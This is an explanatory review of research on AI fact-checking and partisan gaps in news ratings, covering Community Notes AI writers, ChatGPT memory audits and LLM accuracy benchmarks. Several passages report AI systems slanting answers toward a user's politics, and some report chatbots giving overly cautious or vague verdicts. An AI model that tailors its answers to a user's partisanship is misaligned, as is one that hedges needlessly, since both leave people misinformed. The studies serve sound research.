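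The more worrying finding in that study is that people's responses to Grok's fact-checks divided along party lines when they knew Grok had produced them, whereas responses to Perplexity's did not. Experiments that describe a source only as "AI" can miss this effect. If a platform named a chatbot with a strong political reputation, even identical verdicts might influence one side more than the other.

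Letting people choose their AI assistant can also leave one side with less accurate help. In the two studies by He and colleagues, the right-leaning bot, which most conservatives chose when given the option, correctly identified 80–86% of true headlines, compared with 88–91% for the left-leaning bot. But ordinary chatbots, which aren't limited to one side's news sources, may not differ in this way.

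### Different answers for each user

Two people can also get different help from the same chatbot. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT statements typical of Democratic or Republican voters without mentioning either party, and its later answers depended on which set it received. They did not check the answers' accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether either side got worse information.

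Researchers at Princeton tested how much this matters with real accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 users in five states, collected in the last days before the November midterms. A browser extension asked each user's ChatGPT account the same election questions four times, twice with memory on, which lets ChatGPT draw on the user's earlier conversations, and twice with it off.

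Two AI models then rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans). They were not told whether ChatGPT had used its memory. Two answers to the same question differ a little by chance. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than that, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side (p < 0.05). That is a little under 0.1 points, so memory would move the answers given to a Democrat and a Republican less than 0.2 points further apart. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources cited.

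Some individual differences were much larger. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with it, which recommended voting for the Democrat. A Republican in Ohio who asked about prescription drug costs got answers rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so ChatGPT moved towards the user's side by becoming more balanced.

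The audit measured ChatGPT's answers and did not measure how people rate news. Most of its questions were about candidates, policies and voting, which leave more room for differences in emphasis than a verdict on a factual claim does. Memory would widen the partisan gap in news ratings only if it changed what ChatGPT tells people about particular stories and raters followed those answers. Even if the full average slant carried over to ratings on a seven-point scale, the gap would grow by less than 0.2 points.

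A platform can also prevent most of this in its own rating tasks by giving every rater the same AI summary, rather than letting raters choose a chatbot that suits their politics or receive a personalised answer. Some raters may still give the summary less weight than others, and the platform can't easily stop them from also consulting their own chatbots.

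## What happens when AI writes the notes that a partisan crowd rates

AI now writes most of the notes that appear under posts on X, but volunteers still decide which ones appear. The partisan gap here is the difference in how left-leaning and right-leaning raters score notes, not news stories. In the best data available, both groups prefer AI-written notes to human-written ones, but left-leaning raters prefer them much more strongly.

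### How AI writers joined Community Notes

X announced in July 2025 that developers could connect AI writers to Community Notes, and it admitted the first one on 2 September. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes for X and also built its largest AI writer.

AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have flagged as possibly misleading, by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether a post is true. Before a new writer can publish, X checks its 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must not look like harassment or abuse. A classifier also checks whether the notes address the claims in the posts without adding opinion.

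After that, the number of notes a writer may publish each day depends mainly on its recent success:

Hit rate = (notes found helpful − notes found unhelpful) ÷ all notes

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. AI writers can delete their own notes, but only people can rate notes. AI-written notes have to pass the same bridging test as human ones, and the rating form labels them as AI-written.

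AI's share of published notes has grown quickly. In late 2025, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. By September, six accounts wrote 55%, as DiResta reports in *Briefing* (2026).

### A field test with 108,169 ratings

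Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each flagged post, Grok searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to include outlets from the left, centre and right. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then assessed whether the post needed a note. It skipped 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead and 6.9% because the evidence was too weak. For the rest, it wrote a note of up to 280 characters with at least one link.

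The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts. In total, 42,521 volunteers gave these notes 108,169 ratings.

Human notes did better by X's own measure: it displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 13.1% of the AI notes. But the AI writer had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first.

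Earlier notes are visible for longer and in more prominent positions, so they collect more ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22. X's algorithm pulls every note's score towards zero unless many favourable ratings outweigh the pull, so a note with few ratings can score lower than an equally good note with many. People who rated two notes on the same post may also have learned something from one that affected how they rated the other.

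Li and Bakker dealt with these problems in two ways. Their main analysis used individual ratings instead of the notes' final scores, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It adjusted for how generous each rater was and how well each note did overall. Among politically central raters, AI notes scored 0.104 higher than human ones.

They also recalculated the notes' scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, so that the same people judged the AI and human notes. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant advantage. A slightly higher share of the AI notes would have been good enough to display (2.40% against 1.89%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

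The advantage is modest in other comparisons too. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%. When Li and Bakker compared the scores X actually gave the notes and counted every post equally, AI notes scored higher in only 46.4% of the comparisons, though that figure isn't adjusted for the AI's late start.

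### The partisan gap in ratings of notes

One version of the main analysis sorts raters into left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning groups using the viewpoint factors that bridging assigns them. Li and Bakker don't report the partisan gap, but their published coefficients are enough to calculate it.

A neutral rater's predicted score for a human note is 0.785. For a human note, the model subtracts 0.031 if the rater leans left and 0.059 if the rater leans right. For an AI note, it adds 0.098 for everyone, then subtracts a further 0.003 for left-leaning raters and 0.086 for right-leaning ones:

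Left-leaning rater, AI note: 0.785 + 0.098 − 0.031 − 0.003 = 0.849

Right-leaning rater, AI note: 0.785 + 0.098 − 0.059 − 0.086 = 0.738

| Predicted helpfulness (0–1), calculated from the published coefficients | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human notes | 0.754 | 0.726 | 0.028 |
| AI notes | 0.849 | 0.738 | 0.111 |
| Advantage of AI notes | 0.095 | 0.012 | 0.083 |

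Left-leaning and right-leaning raters both rate AI notes higher than human-written ones, but the gap between the two groups grows from about 0.03 to 0.11. It grows almost entirely because left-leaning raters prefer AI notes more strongly.

The raw percentages show the same pattern, though less strongly. Left-leaning raters found the average human note helpful 68.1% of the time and right-leaning raters 67.5%, a difference of less than one percentage point. For AI notes, the figures were 79.6% and 73.1%, a difference of more than six points. Right-leaning raters favored AI notes by nearly six points in the raw percentages, but their preference is close to zero in the model.

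The choice of posts explains only a little of the wider gap. About half of the AI notes were on posts where no person had written one, and those posts might have divided raters in unusual ways. On posts that had both kinds of note, the left-right difference for AI notes was still about 5 points.

The size of the change is less certain than the model's tiny standard errors imply, because they don't allow for some notes appealing more to one side than others do. Li and Bakker also ran a version with standard errors that do. For raters half a point to the left and right of centre on the viewpoint scale, the gap in that version is 0.12 wider for AI notes, with a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.21. The gap is therefore probably wider for AI notes, but the difference could be much less or much more than 0.083.

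### Why the gap might be wider for AI notes

Raters knew which notes AI had written, so they may have been reacting to the label. Perhaps left-leaning raters trust AI more, or right-leaning raters give it less credit for the same work. Comparing identical notes with and without the label would test this, but X labels every AI-written note.

AI notes were also more likely than human ones to cite Reuters (7.7% against 1.6%), the BBC (4.2% against 1.1%) and the fact-checking site Snopes (3.9% against 0.7%). Human notes more often cited other posts on X (18.7% against 4.2%). Since conservatives tend to trust mainstream outlets and fact-checkers less, these citations may have raised AI notes' ratings more among left-leaning raters. Li and Bakker tested whether citing particular sites was associated with higher ratings overall, but not whether left- and right-leaning raters reacted differently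 to them.

Writing style seems a less likely explanation. The AI notes were longer and harder to read, with more links and less abusive language. When Li and Bakker adjusted for these features and for emotional tone, the relationship between raters' politics and their preference for AI notes hardly changed.

Raters' reasons for their scores suggest that they found AI notes less partisan than human notes overall. Among raters with reservations about a note, 15.4% called the AI notes argumentative or biased, compared with 22.3% for human notes on the same posts. But they were more likely to say an AI note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Li and Bakker don't break down these complaints by raters' politics, so either side could be making most of them.

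The calculation also can't show whether raters favoured their own party. It compares left-leaning with right-leaning raters across all the notes, without separating notes that correct Republicans' posts from notes that correct Democrats'. Right-leaning raters might be less favourable towards all AI notes, or only towards those that correct their own side. The result also isn't direct evidence about AI assistance for people who rate news, because these volunteers were rating the AI's notes, not using AI to help them rate something else.

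A wider gap doesn't necessarily make it harder for a note to pass the bridging test. If the two groups are equally lenient, the result depends on the average of their ratings. That average rises from 0.740 for human notes to about 0.794 for AI notes, because left-leaning raters like the AI notes much more and right-leaning raters like them no less. AI can therefore produce notes that are more acceptable to both sides even as their ratings move further apart.

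### AI feedback on notes that people write

AI can also help people improve their own notes. The experiment in which Democrats and Republicans wrote notes in pairs found that teamwork could help, but both people must be available at once. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025) tested whether AI could act as a partner who disagrees.

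In one experiment, 455 Democrats and 438 Republicans each wrote a note on one of 40 political posts. GPT-4 then gave each person one of three kinds of feedback, chosen at random. Argumentative feedback challenged the note, supportive feedback added to its case, and neutral feedback only reworded it. Participants had seven minutes to revise their notes. A separate group of 1,354 Democrats and Republicans rated the original and revised versions for helpfulness from 0 to 10.

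Notes were more likely to improve when the revised version was closer in meaning to the feedback, according to raters from both parties. The published coefficients imply that a 0.1 increase in similarity, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, raised the odds of a better result by about 43% in Democrats' ratings and 28% in Republicans'.

People used argumentative feedback less than the other kinds. When they did use it, raters from both parties were more likely to judge their notes improved than when they used neutral feedback. Its advantage over supportive feedback was clear only in Republicans' ratings; in Democrats' ratings, the two had nearly identical coefficients (3.71 and 3.66).

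The experiment doesn't show that arguing with writers produces better notes on average. Mohammadi and Yasseri assigned the type of feedback at random, but participants chose how much of it to use, and the main results depend on that choice. People who used the criticism may already have been more diligent. The similarity measure also means something different in the neutral group, where the feedback reworded the participant's own note, so someone who changed nothing would still score highly.

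The results also don't show whether the partisan gap changed. For each party's raters, the analysis records only whether a note improved, stayed about the same or got worse, so a note could improve among both parties' raters while their scores moved further apart.

Mohammadi and Yasseri told about half of the participants that the feedback came from a human expert. When the post came from the other party, people used argumentative feedback slightly more if they thought AI had written it (0.777 versus 0.762 on the similarity scale), but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.29). This result gives little support to the idea that partisans listen to AI because they see it as neutral.

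### Notes that AI drafts and people revise

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes. When one of the more successful human note writers flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Volunteers rate the draft and can suggest changes or explain what is wrong with it, and Grok may then revise it.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of AI-written notes that X had produced by 5 May. The notes generally became more helpful as people commented on them. The biggest improvements followed suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim. This fits the idea that disagreement helps, although this part of the analysis covered only 285 revisions.

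Despite these improvements, collaborative notes were less likely to appear publicly than notes written by people alone or AI alone. De and colleagues say a shortage of ratings was a major cause. Most of the collaborative notes were on posts that had no other kind of note, so they may still add something even if only a small share appear.

### X's evaluation and R Street's

X says AI writers have helped increase the number of notes it displays each day by 86.0%. Miller and colleagues calculated this figure by comparing the 28 days before the first AI writer joined with the 28 days ending 20 September 2026. They describe AI writing as an addition to human work. Among posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people.

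X has an interest in this result, since it runs the system and wrote most of the AI notes. Outsiders can check the figures because the company has published its code and data. But the 86.0% is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't show how many notes people would have written without AI.

A rough calculation suggests that the daily number of displayed notes written by people fell by at least 16% after AI writers joined, so AI did not simply add to human output. For every 100 notes X displayed each day before AI writers joined, it displayed 186 a year later. If X's six accounts wrote 55% of those, everyone else wrote about 84. This assumes that the September figures from X and DiResta cover similar enough periods to combine.

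AI may have caused some of that fall by getting to posts first. X's AI writer published the earliest surviving note on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed one. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw no need to write an alternative on posts with only AI notes, but some of those people might have written the note themselves if AI hadn't. But human participation was already weakening. Indicator found that 67% of people who wrote their first note in January 2024 wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025.

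The R Street Institute, a think tank, studied an earlier period, from September 2025 to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of displayed ones. The institute is independent of X, but its report argues for light regulation of platforms and presents Community Notes as a success of that approach. It found that people kept writing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew, which supports X's claim that AI was adding to human-written notes rather than replacing them, at least in those months.

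Its finding was that AI notes succeed about twice as often as human ones, but much of AI's apparent advantage may come from working on posts that many people already want corrected. In Li and Bakker's field test, human notes on flagged posts also succeeded about twice as often as the average human note.

R Street Institute also reports a success rate that leaves out notes without a final verdict:

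Verdict success rate = helpful notes ÷ (helpful notes + unhelpful notes)

AI notes had a success rate of 88.8%, and human notes 68.5%. This measure usefully excludes notes that too few people rated, but it also excludes notes that X blocked because their support came mainly from one side. Suppose that X displays 8 of a writer's 100 notes, finds 2 unhelpful, blocks 30 for one-sided support and leaves 60 without enough ratings. The writer's success rate is 80%, or 8 of the 10 notes that were either displayed or found unhelpful, even though X blocked nearly four times as many notes for one-sided support as it displayed. A high rate is therefore not evidence that AI notes appeal to both sides.

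### A few bots write most of the notes

X itself ran most of the successful AI accounts that write Community Notes. Indicator described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers when it reported in May that eight AI accounts were writing half of the visible notes. DiResta reports that six accounts using X's Community Writer produced more than 90% of all AI notes in September. X now writes most of the notes that users see, although Community Notes was supposed to move decisions about misinformation from the company to its users.

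Miller and colleagues say that X's Community Writer uses the same lists of posts as outside AI writers and has the same quotas. But X can use its own models and data without paying what outsiders pay. The Community Writer generated about 240,000 drafts in June, of which about 3,600 became displayed notes. DiResta found that about 9% of its submitted notes succeeded, a rate similar to that of other leading bots and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers. X therefore seems to dominate more because of its scale and speed than because its notes are better.

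Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on display shows that people value them. Raters can reject a bad note or write their own, but they have limited time, and 88% of all notes still lack enough ratings. The company that chooses which posts to cover and what to say about them has considerable influence, even if it can't approve its own notes.

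The Community Writer's design may also steer it away from partisan disputes. It uses one model to predict which posts are likely to get a successful note and skips many of the others. Another model, which uses separate counts for raters on each side, deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but a few early objections from one side could remove an accurate note before other raters have seen it. Miller and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

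Partisan raters can block notes even when AI writers keep submitting them. DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes a false rumour that officials had rigged the vote count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Officials and the Associated Press disputed it, and both people and AI submitted notes, but none was approved. DiResta, who built an AI writer to correct election rumours, concludes that accuracy and neutral wording don't guarantee that raters will approve a note.

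Learning that X runs the main bots could itself affect the partisan gap. The Community Writer relies on versions of Grok, and fact-checks identified as Grok's already divide people along party lines. Li and Bakker tested a writer that used Grok only to find evidence, and its notes were labeled only as coming from AI. The gap of 0.11 may therefore be a poor guide to how the two sides rate the notes that X writes now.

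## Whether a smaller partisan gap makes the crowd more accurate

AI assistance can bring liberals' and conservatives' ratings closer together by showing both sides something true about the article or by leading both to copy the AI's verdict. Copying improves the crowd's ratings only if the verdict is accurate enough. Human help raises the same problem. In the Michigan experiment, reviewing shared links produced the most agreement across party lines but helped large panels less than separate searches did.

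### The cost of shared errors

Averaging cancels raters' mistakes only if they make different ones. If n people rate an article, the variance of their average is:

Variance of the average = s² × [r + (1 − r) ÷ n]

Here s is the typical size of one rater's error (its standard deviation) and r is the correlation between any two raters' errors. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is how far the average typically falls from the truth if the errors don't lean in one direction overall. For 20 raters with a typical error of 2 points:

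With r = 0.05: √(4 × [0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 20]) ≈ 0.62

With r = 0.3: √(4 × [0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 20]) ≈ 1.16

The average is nearly twice as far off at the higher correlation, although each rater is as accurate as before. Twenty such raters are about as accurate as three whose errors are unrelated. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the standard error can't fall below s × √r, or 1.10 points when r is 0.3. A thousand of these raters would be less accurate than 20 raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.05.

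r describes only people's mistakes, whereas the correlations of 0.82 to 0.90 that Resnick and colleagues found between liberals' and conservatives' ratings also reflect real differences in quality between articles. Ratings become more correlated when AI helps people see those differences, which shrinks their errors, but also when people copy a faulty AI and so make the same errors. Distinguishing the two cases requires a benchmark from outside the crowd.

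### When a shared adviser still helps

The calculation above kept each rater's typical error fixed at 2 points, but good advice should reduce it. An accurate AI can therefore make a crowd more accurate even while making the raters' errors more alike.

Suppose every rater moves a fraction w of the way from their own rating to the AI's, and the AI's errors are unrelated to the crowd's. The mean squared error (the average of the squared errors) of the crowd's new rating is (1 − w)² times the crowd's old one plus w² times the AI's. The crowd improves if:

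AI's mean squared error < (2 ÷ w − 1) × crowd's mean squared error without AI

If raters move halfway to the AI's rating, the AI can make the crowd more accurate as long as its mean squared error is less than three times the crowd's. If they copy the AI, w is 1 and the AI must be more accurate than the whole crowd. The table shows the results for two hypothetical AIs, with 20 raters who move halfway and whose errors initially have a correlation of 0.05.

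| | No AI | AI with a typical error of 0.5 | AI with a typical error of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's typical error | 2.00 | 1.03 | 1.41 |
| Correlation between raters' errors | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Typical error of the crowd's average | 0.62 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Partisan gap, compared with no AI | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Both AIs halve the partisan gap. The accurate one doubles the correlation between raters' errors but still makes the crowd's average about a third more accurate. The other AI, which is no more accurate than a single rater, improves every individual's ratings but makes the crowd's average much worse. An experiment that scores raters individually could therefore make this AI look successful even though a platform that averages the ratings would be better off without it.

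The condition becomes stricter if the AI tends to make the same mistakes as the crowd. This seems likely with breaking news, when both may rely on the same inaccurate early reports.

### What people do with wrong and unsure verdicts

AI would pose less risk to raters' accuracy if they followed it only when it was right, but the evidence suggests that they often can't tell when it is. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2,159 Americans saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share it. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no fact-checks, fact-checks written by people, or verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, which some participants could choose to skip.

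ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Participants who had to see these verdicts were no more discerning than those who saw none. Their discernment was an estimated 4.5 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 points higher. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines.

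AI can make people less accurate without making them noticeably more or less partisan. When ChatGPT labeled a true headline false, participants' belief in the headline fell by 12.75 points. When its verdict on a false headline was uncertain, belief rose by 9.12 points, though only two headlines fell into that category. The researchers found little evidence that these effects depended on whether a headline suited the participant's politics.

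Newer and better models than ChatGPT 3.5 can mislead people too. The left- and right-leaning chatbots that He and colleagues built on GPT-5.1 were right about 80–91% of headlines, and people also followed them when they were wrong. The table gives the average change in trust on the five-point scale.

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines: first study | True headlines: second study | False headlines: first study | False headlines: second study |
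|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline changed people's opinions about as much as a correct one. People were harder to persuade that a false headline was true. "Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines, possibly because the word sounds like a warning. ChatGPT 3.5's unsure answers did not have this effect. They often began with "It is possible that", which may have sounded like mild support.

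These averages suggest roughly how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm. If people reacted the same way however often it erred, the effects of its correct and wrong verdicts would cancel out at an accuracy of about 50% on true headlines and 24–37% on false ones. The chatbots tested by He and colleagues were far more accurate than that, so they helped people on average. But this threshold is low for a crowd, because a chatbot's wrong verdict pushes most raters in the same direction, and averaging their ratings can't undo the mistake.

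### More agreement, same accuracy

In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), raters came to agree more without becoming more accurate. The researchers asked 124 Mechanical Turk workers to classify short extracts from political news as left, centre or right. Each worker judged three extracts, saw a label and an explanation from GPT-4o, and then judged them again. The researchers compared the answers with the political slant that AllSides, a media-rating company, assigns to each publisher.

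Agreement among workers rose from 0.18 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. But their answers matched the reference labels 47% of the time both before and after they saw the AI's. The overall figure hides two opposite changes:

| | Match before AI | Match after AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's label matched the reference | 68% | 76% |
| AI's label differed from the reference | 26% | 18% |

The AI matched the reference labels 49% of the time, so its good and bad advice cancelled out almost exactly. Workers' confidence rose by nearly half a point on a seven-point scale whether or not the AI's label matched the reference label.

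Workers agreed with the AI's answer in 131 of their 372 comments, disagreed in only 32, and gave no reaction in half. Their choices were more independent than their comments suggest. Their final labels still differed from the AI's 28% of the time, and they changed only 51 of their 372 original answers.

The form of the explanation seems to have mattered more than its quality. Among workers who had disagreed with the AI, 42% switched to its label after reading a three-point explanation and 15% after reading one sentence. If we use these shares as rough values of w in the hypothetical crowd of 20, an AI with a typical error of 2 points would slightly improve the average at 0.15 but make it worse at 0.42. Explanations also helped in the experiment by Horne and colleagues, but their AI was always right. With a less reliable AI, a persuasive explanation could do more harm than no explanation.

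The study is a limited guide to credibility ratings. Workers judged slant, which is more subjective than accuracy, and a publisher's usual slant may not fit every extract. Two trained researchers matched the reference labels 90% and 82% of the time. No workers reconsidered their judgments without AI, so some of the changes may have had another cause. The sample included only 21 Republicans, too few to draw strong conclusions about the partisan gap.

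### How well AI judges news

Whether a platform's AI meets the accuracy condition depends heavily on the evidence it has. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. (The same four researchers ran the headline experiment with ChatGPT 3.5.) The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels or an option for insufficient information. The researchers scored them by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six labels equal weight.

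Without help, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Models designed to reason at length scored just 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with search and almost never cited a source. Giving models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles helped most, raising the best setup's score from 0.27 to 0.90, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

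That result is less impressive than it looks, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the top six results 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding the verdict and repeating it. Repeating existing verdicts would still be useful on social media, where old falsehoods often come back. But the result doesn't show that models can assess evidence on their own, and this method won't help with a story that nobody has checked.

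Newer models do better, though how much better depends on the test. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 3,135 political and news prompts in May 2026, with web search available. Automatic judges that the researchers had calibrated against journalists and policy experts checked the answers.

| | Answers with no false claims | False claims, as a share of all claims | Politically neutral answers | Lean of the other answers, where clear |
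|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 0.85% | 74.8% | Left, 15.5 to 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 3.07% | 83.0% | Left, 4.9 to 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 4.30% | 82.2% | Left, 12.7 to 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.1% | 3.62% | 70.1% | Right, 4.2 to 1 |

The first two columns differ so much because a typical answer contained 11 to 19 claims, and one false claim was enough to fail the whole answer. A rater who wants to know whether a single claim is true may therefore get better advice than the first column suggests. The ranking is also uncertain, because the automatic fact-checker ran partly on GPT-5.5 and could have favoured that model's own answers. The fact-checker also tended to reject claims that human experts accepted, and the experts themselves agreed only moderately about which claims were false (0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

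Two other tests show the importance of evidence. *LiveFact* (2026) gave leading models evidence that contradicted false claims. The models missed 16.55% of the false claims by being too cautious, but only 0.22% by making something up. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 popular chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January 2026. An earlier NewsGuard audit (2025) found a rate of 35%, but the drop may not mean chatbots have improved, since each audit uses a small set of claims. The chatbots in these audits had to find the evidence themselves, which probably explains part of the contrast with *LiveFact*.

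An AI assistant that is too cautious can also mislead raters. Wack and Warren studied requests to Grok, which gave a mixed verdict on about a fifth of the posts. When they had a Perplexity model judge a sample of these posts, it reached a clear verdict on 167 and rated 100 of those accurate. Users also had little chance to check Grok's reasoning, because only 30.4% of its answers named or linked to a source. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

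For a crowd, the AI's accuracy should be compared with the crowd's own. Grok-3 agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with one another, and the balanced crowd of Allen and colleagues did almost as well as a single fact-checker. This comparison is rough because the posts and measures differ. But if an AI and a crowd are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, giving the AI any weight below 1 will improve the crowd's average, and moving ratings halfway to the AI's will cut the average's typical error by 29%. So the case for AI assistance is reasonably strong for stories with good evidence online, but weaker for new stories from dubious sites, which crowds also struggle to rate.

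### Political lean as a shared error

An AI with a political lean can narrow the partisan gap in a balanced crowd while making the crowd's average less accurate. Suppose an article with a liberal slant deserves a credibility rating of 4. Liberals give it 5 and conservatives give it 3, so their errors cancel and the average is correct. A left-leaning AI then rates it 5, and everyone moves halfway towards that rating. Liberals stay at 5 and conservatives rise to 4. The partisan gap shrinks from two points to one, but the average is now half a point too high.

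Several studies find that models lean left when they judge or discuss American news. Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, had three models (Llama 3.3, Mixtral and GPT-OSS) rate 27 American outlets and 20 German ones. They compared the ratings with public surveys and with expert ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The correlations for the American outlets' credibility were:

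| Group | Correlation with the three models | Correlation with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.80 to 0.84 | – |
| Democrats | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Independents | −0.05 to 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Republicans | −0.24 to −0.01 | −0.47 |

The models' ratings were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', but so were the experts', and by a wider margin. Neves and colleagues suggest that the models may lean left because their ratings follow those of experts, not because they have a political bias. This lean is a sign of accuracy if the experts are right about the outlets, but if the experts share a bias, the models will pass it on to raters of both parties, and comparing the raters with experts won't reveal it.

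The models may also have memorised the experts' ratings during training, so their high correlation with experts is weak evidence that they could judge an outlet nobody had rated. GPT-OSS named Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides in 1.8% of its explanations. The pattern was less clear in Germany, where Llama's credibility ratings correlated more closely with those of right-leaning liberals than left-leaning ones.

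The GPT search models that DeVerna and colleagues tested cited mostly left-leaning sources, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. Nearly 99% of the sources had a good credibility rating from NewsGuard. As with the expert ratings, it isn't clear how much of the lean is bias and how much reflects which outlets are reliable.

*NewsBench* measures the political lean of AI answers, using standards that experts from different political perspectives helped write. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's answers were not neutral, and nearly all of those with a clear lean leaned left. Grok's mostly leaned right. An AI that most people see as neutral could still shift a whole crowd's ratings in one direction, and raters who trust its neutrality would have less reason to question its answers.

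A platform could reduce this risk by randomly assigning raters to different AIs, instead of showing everyone the same verdict or letting people choose an AI that suits their politics. Existing chatbots seem to make different mistakes. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both checked, and opposite verdicts on 13.6%. Raters who saw different AIs would probably agree less than raters who all saw the same one, but their average could be more accurate because the AIs' errors would partly cancel.
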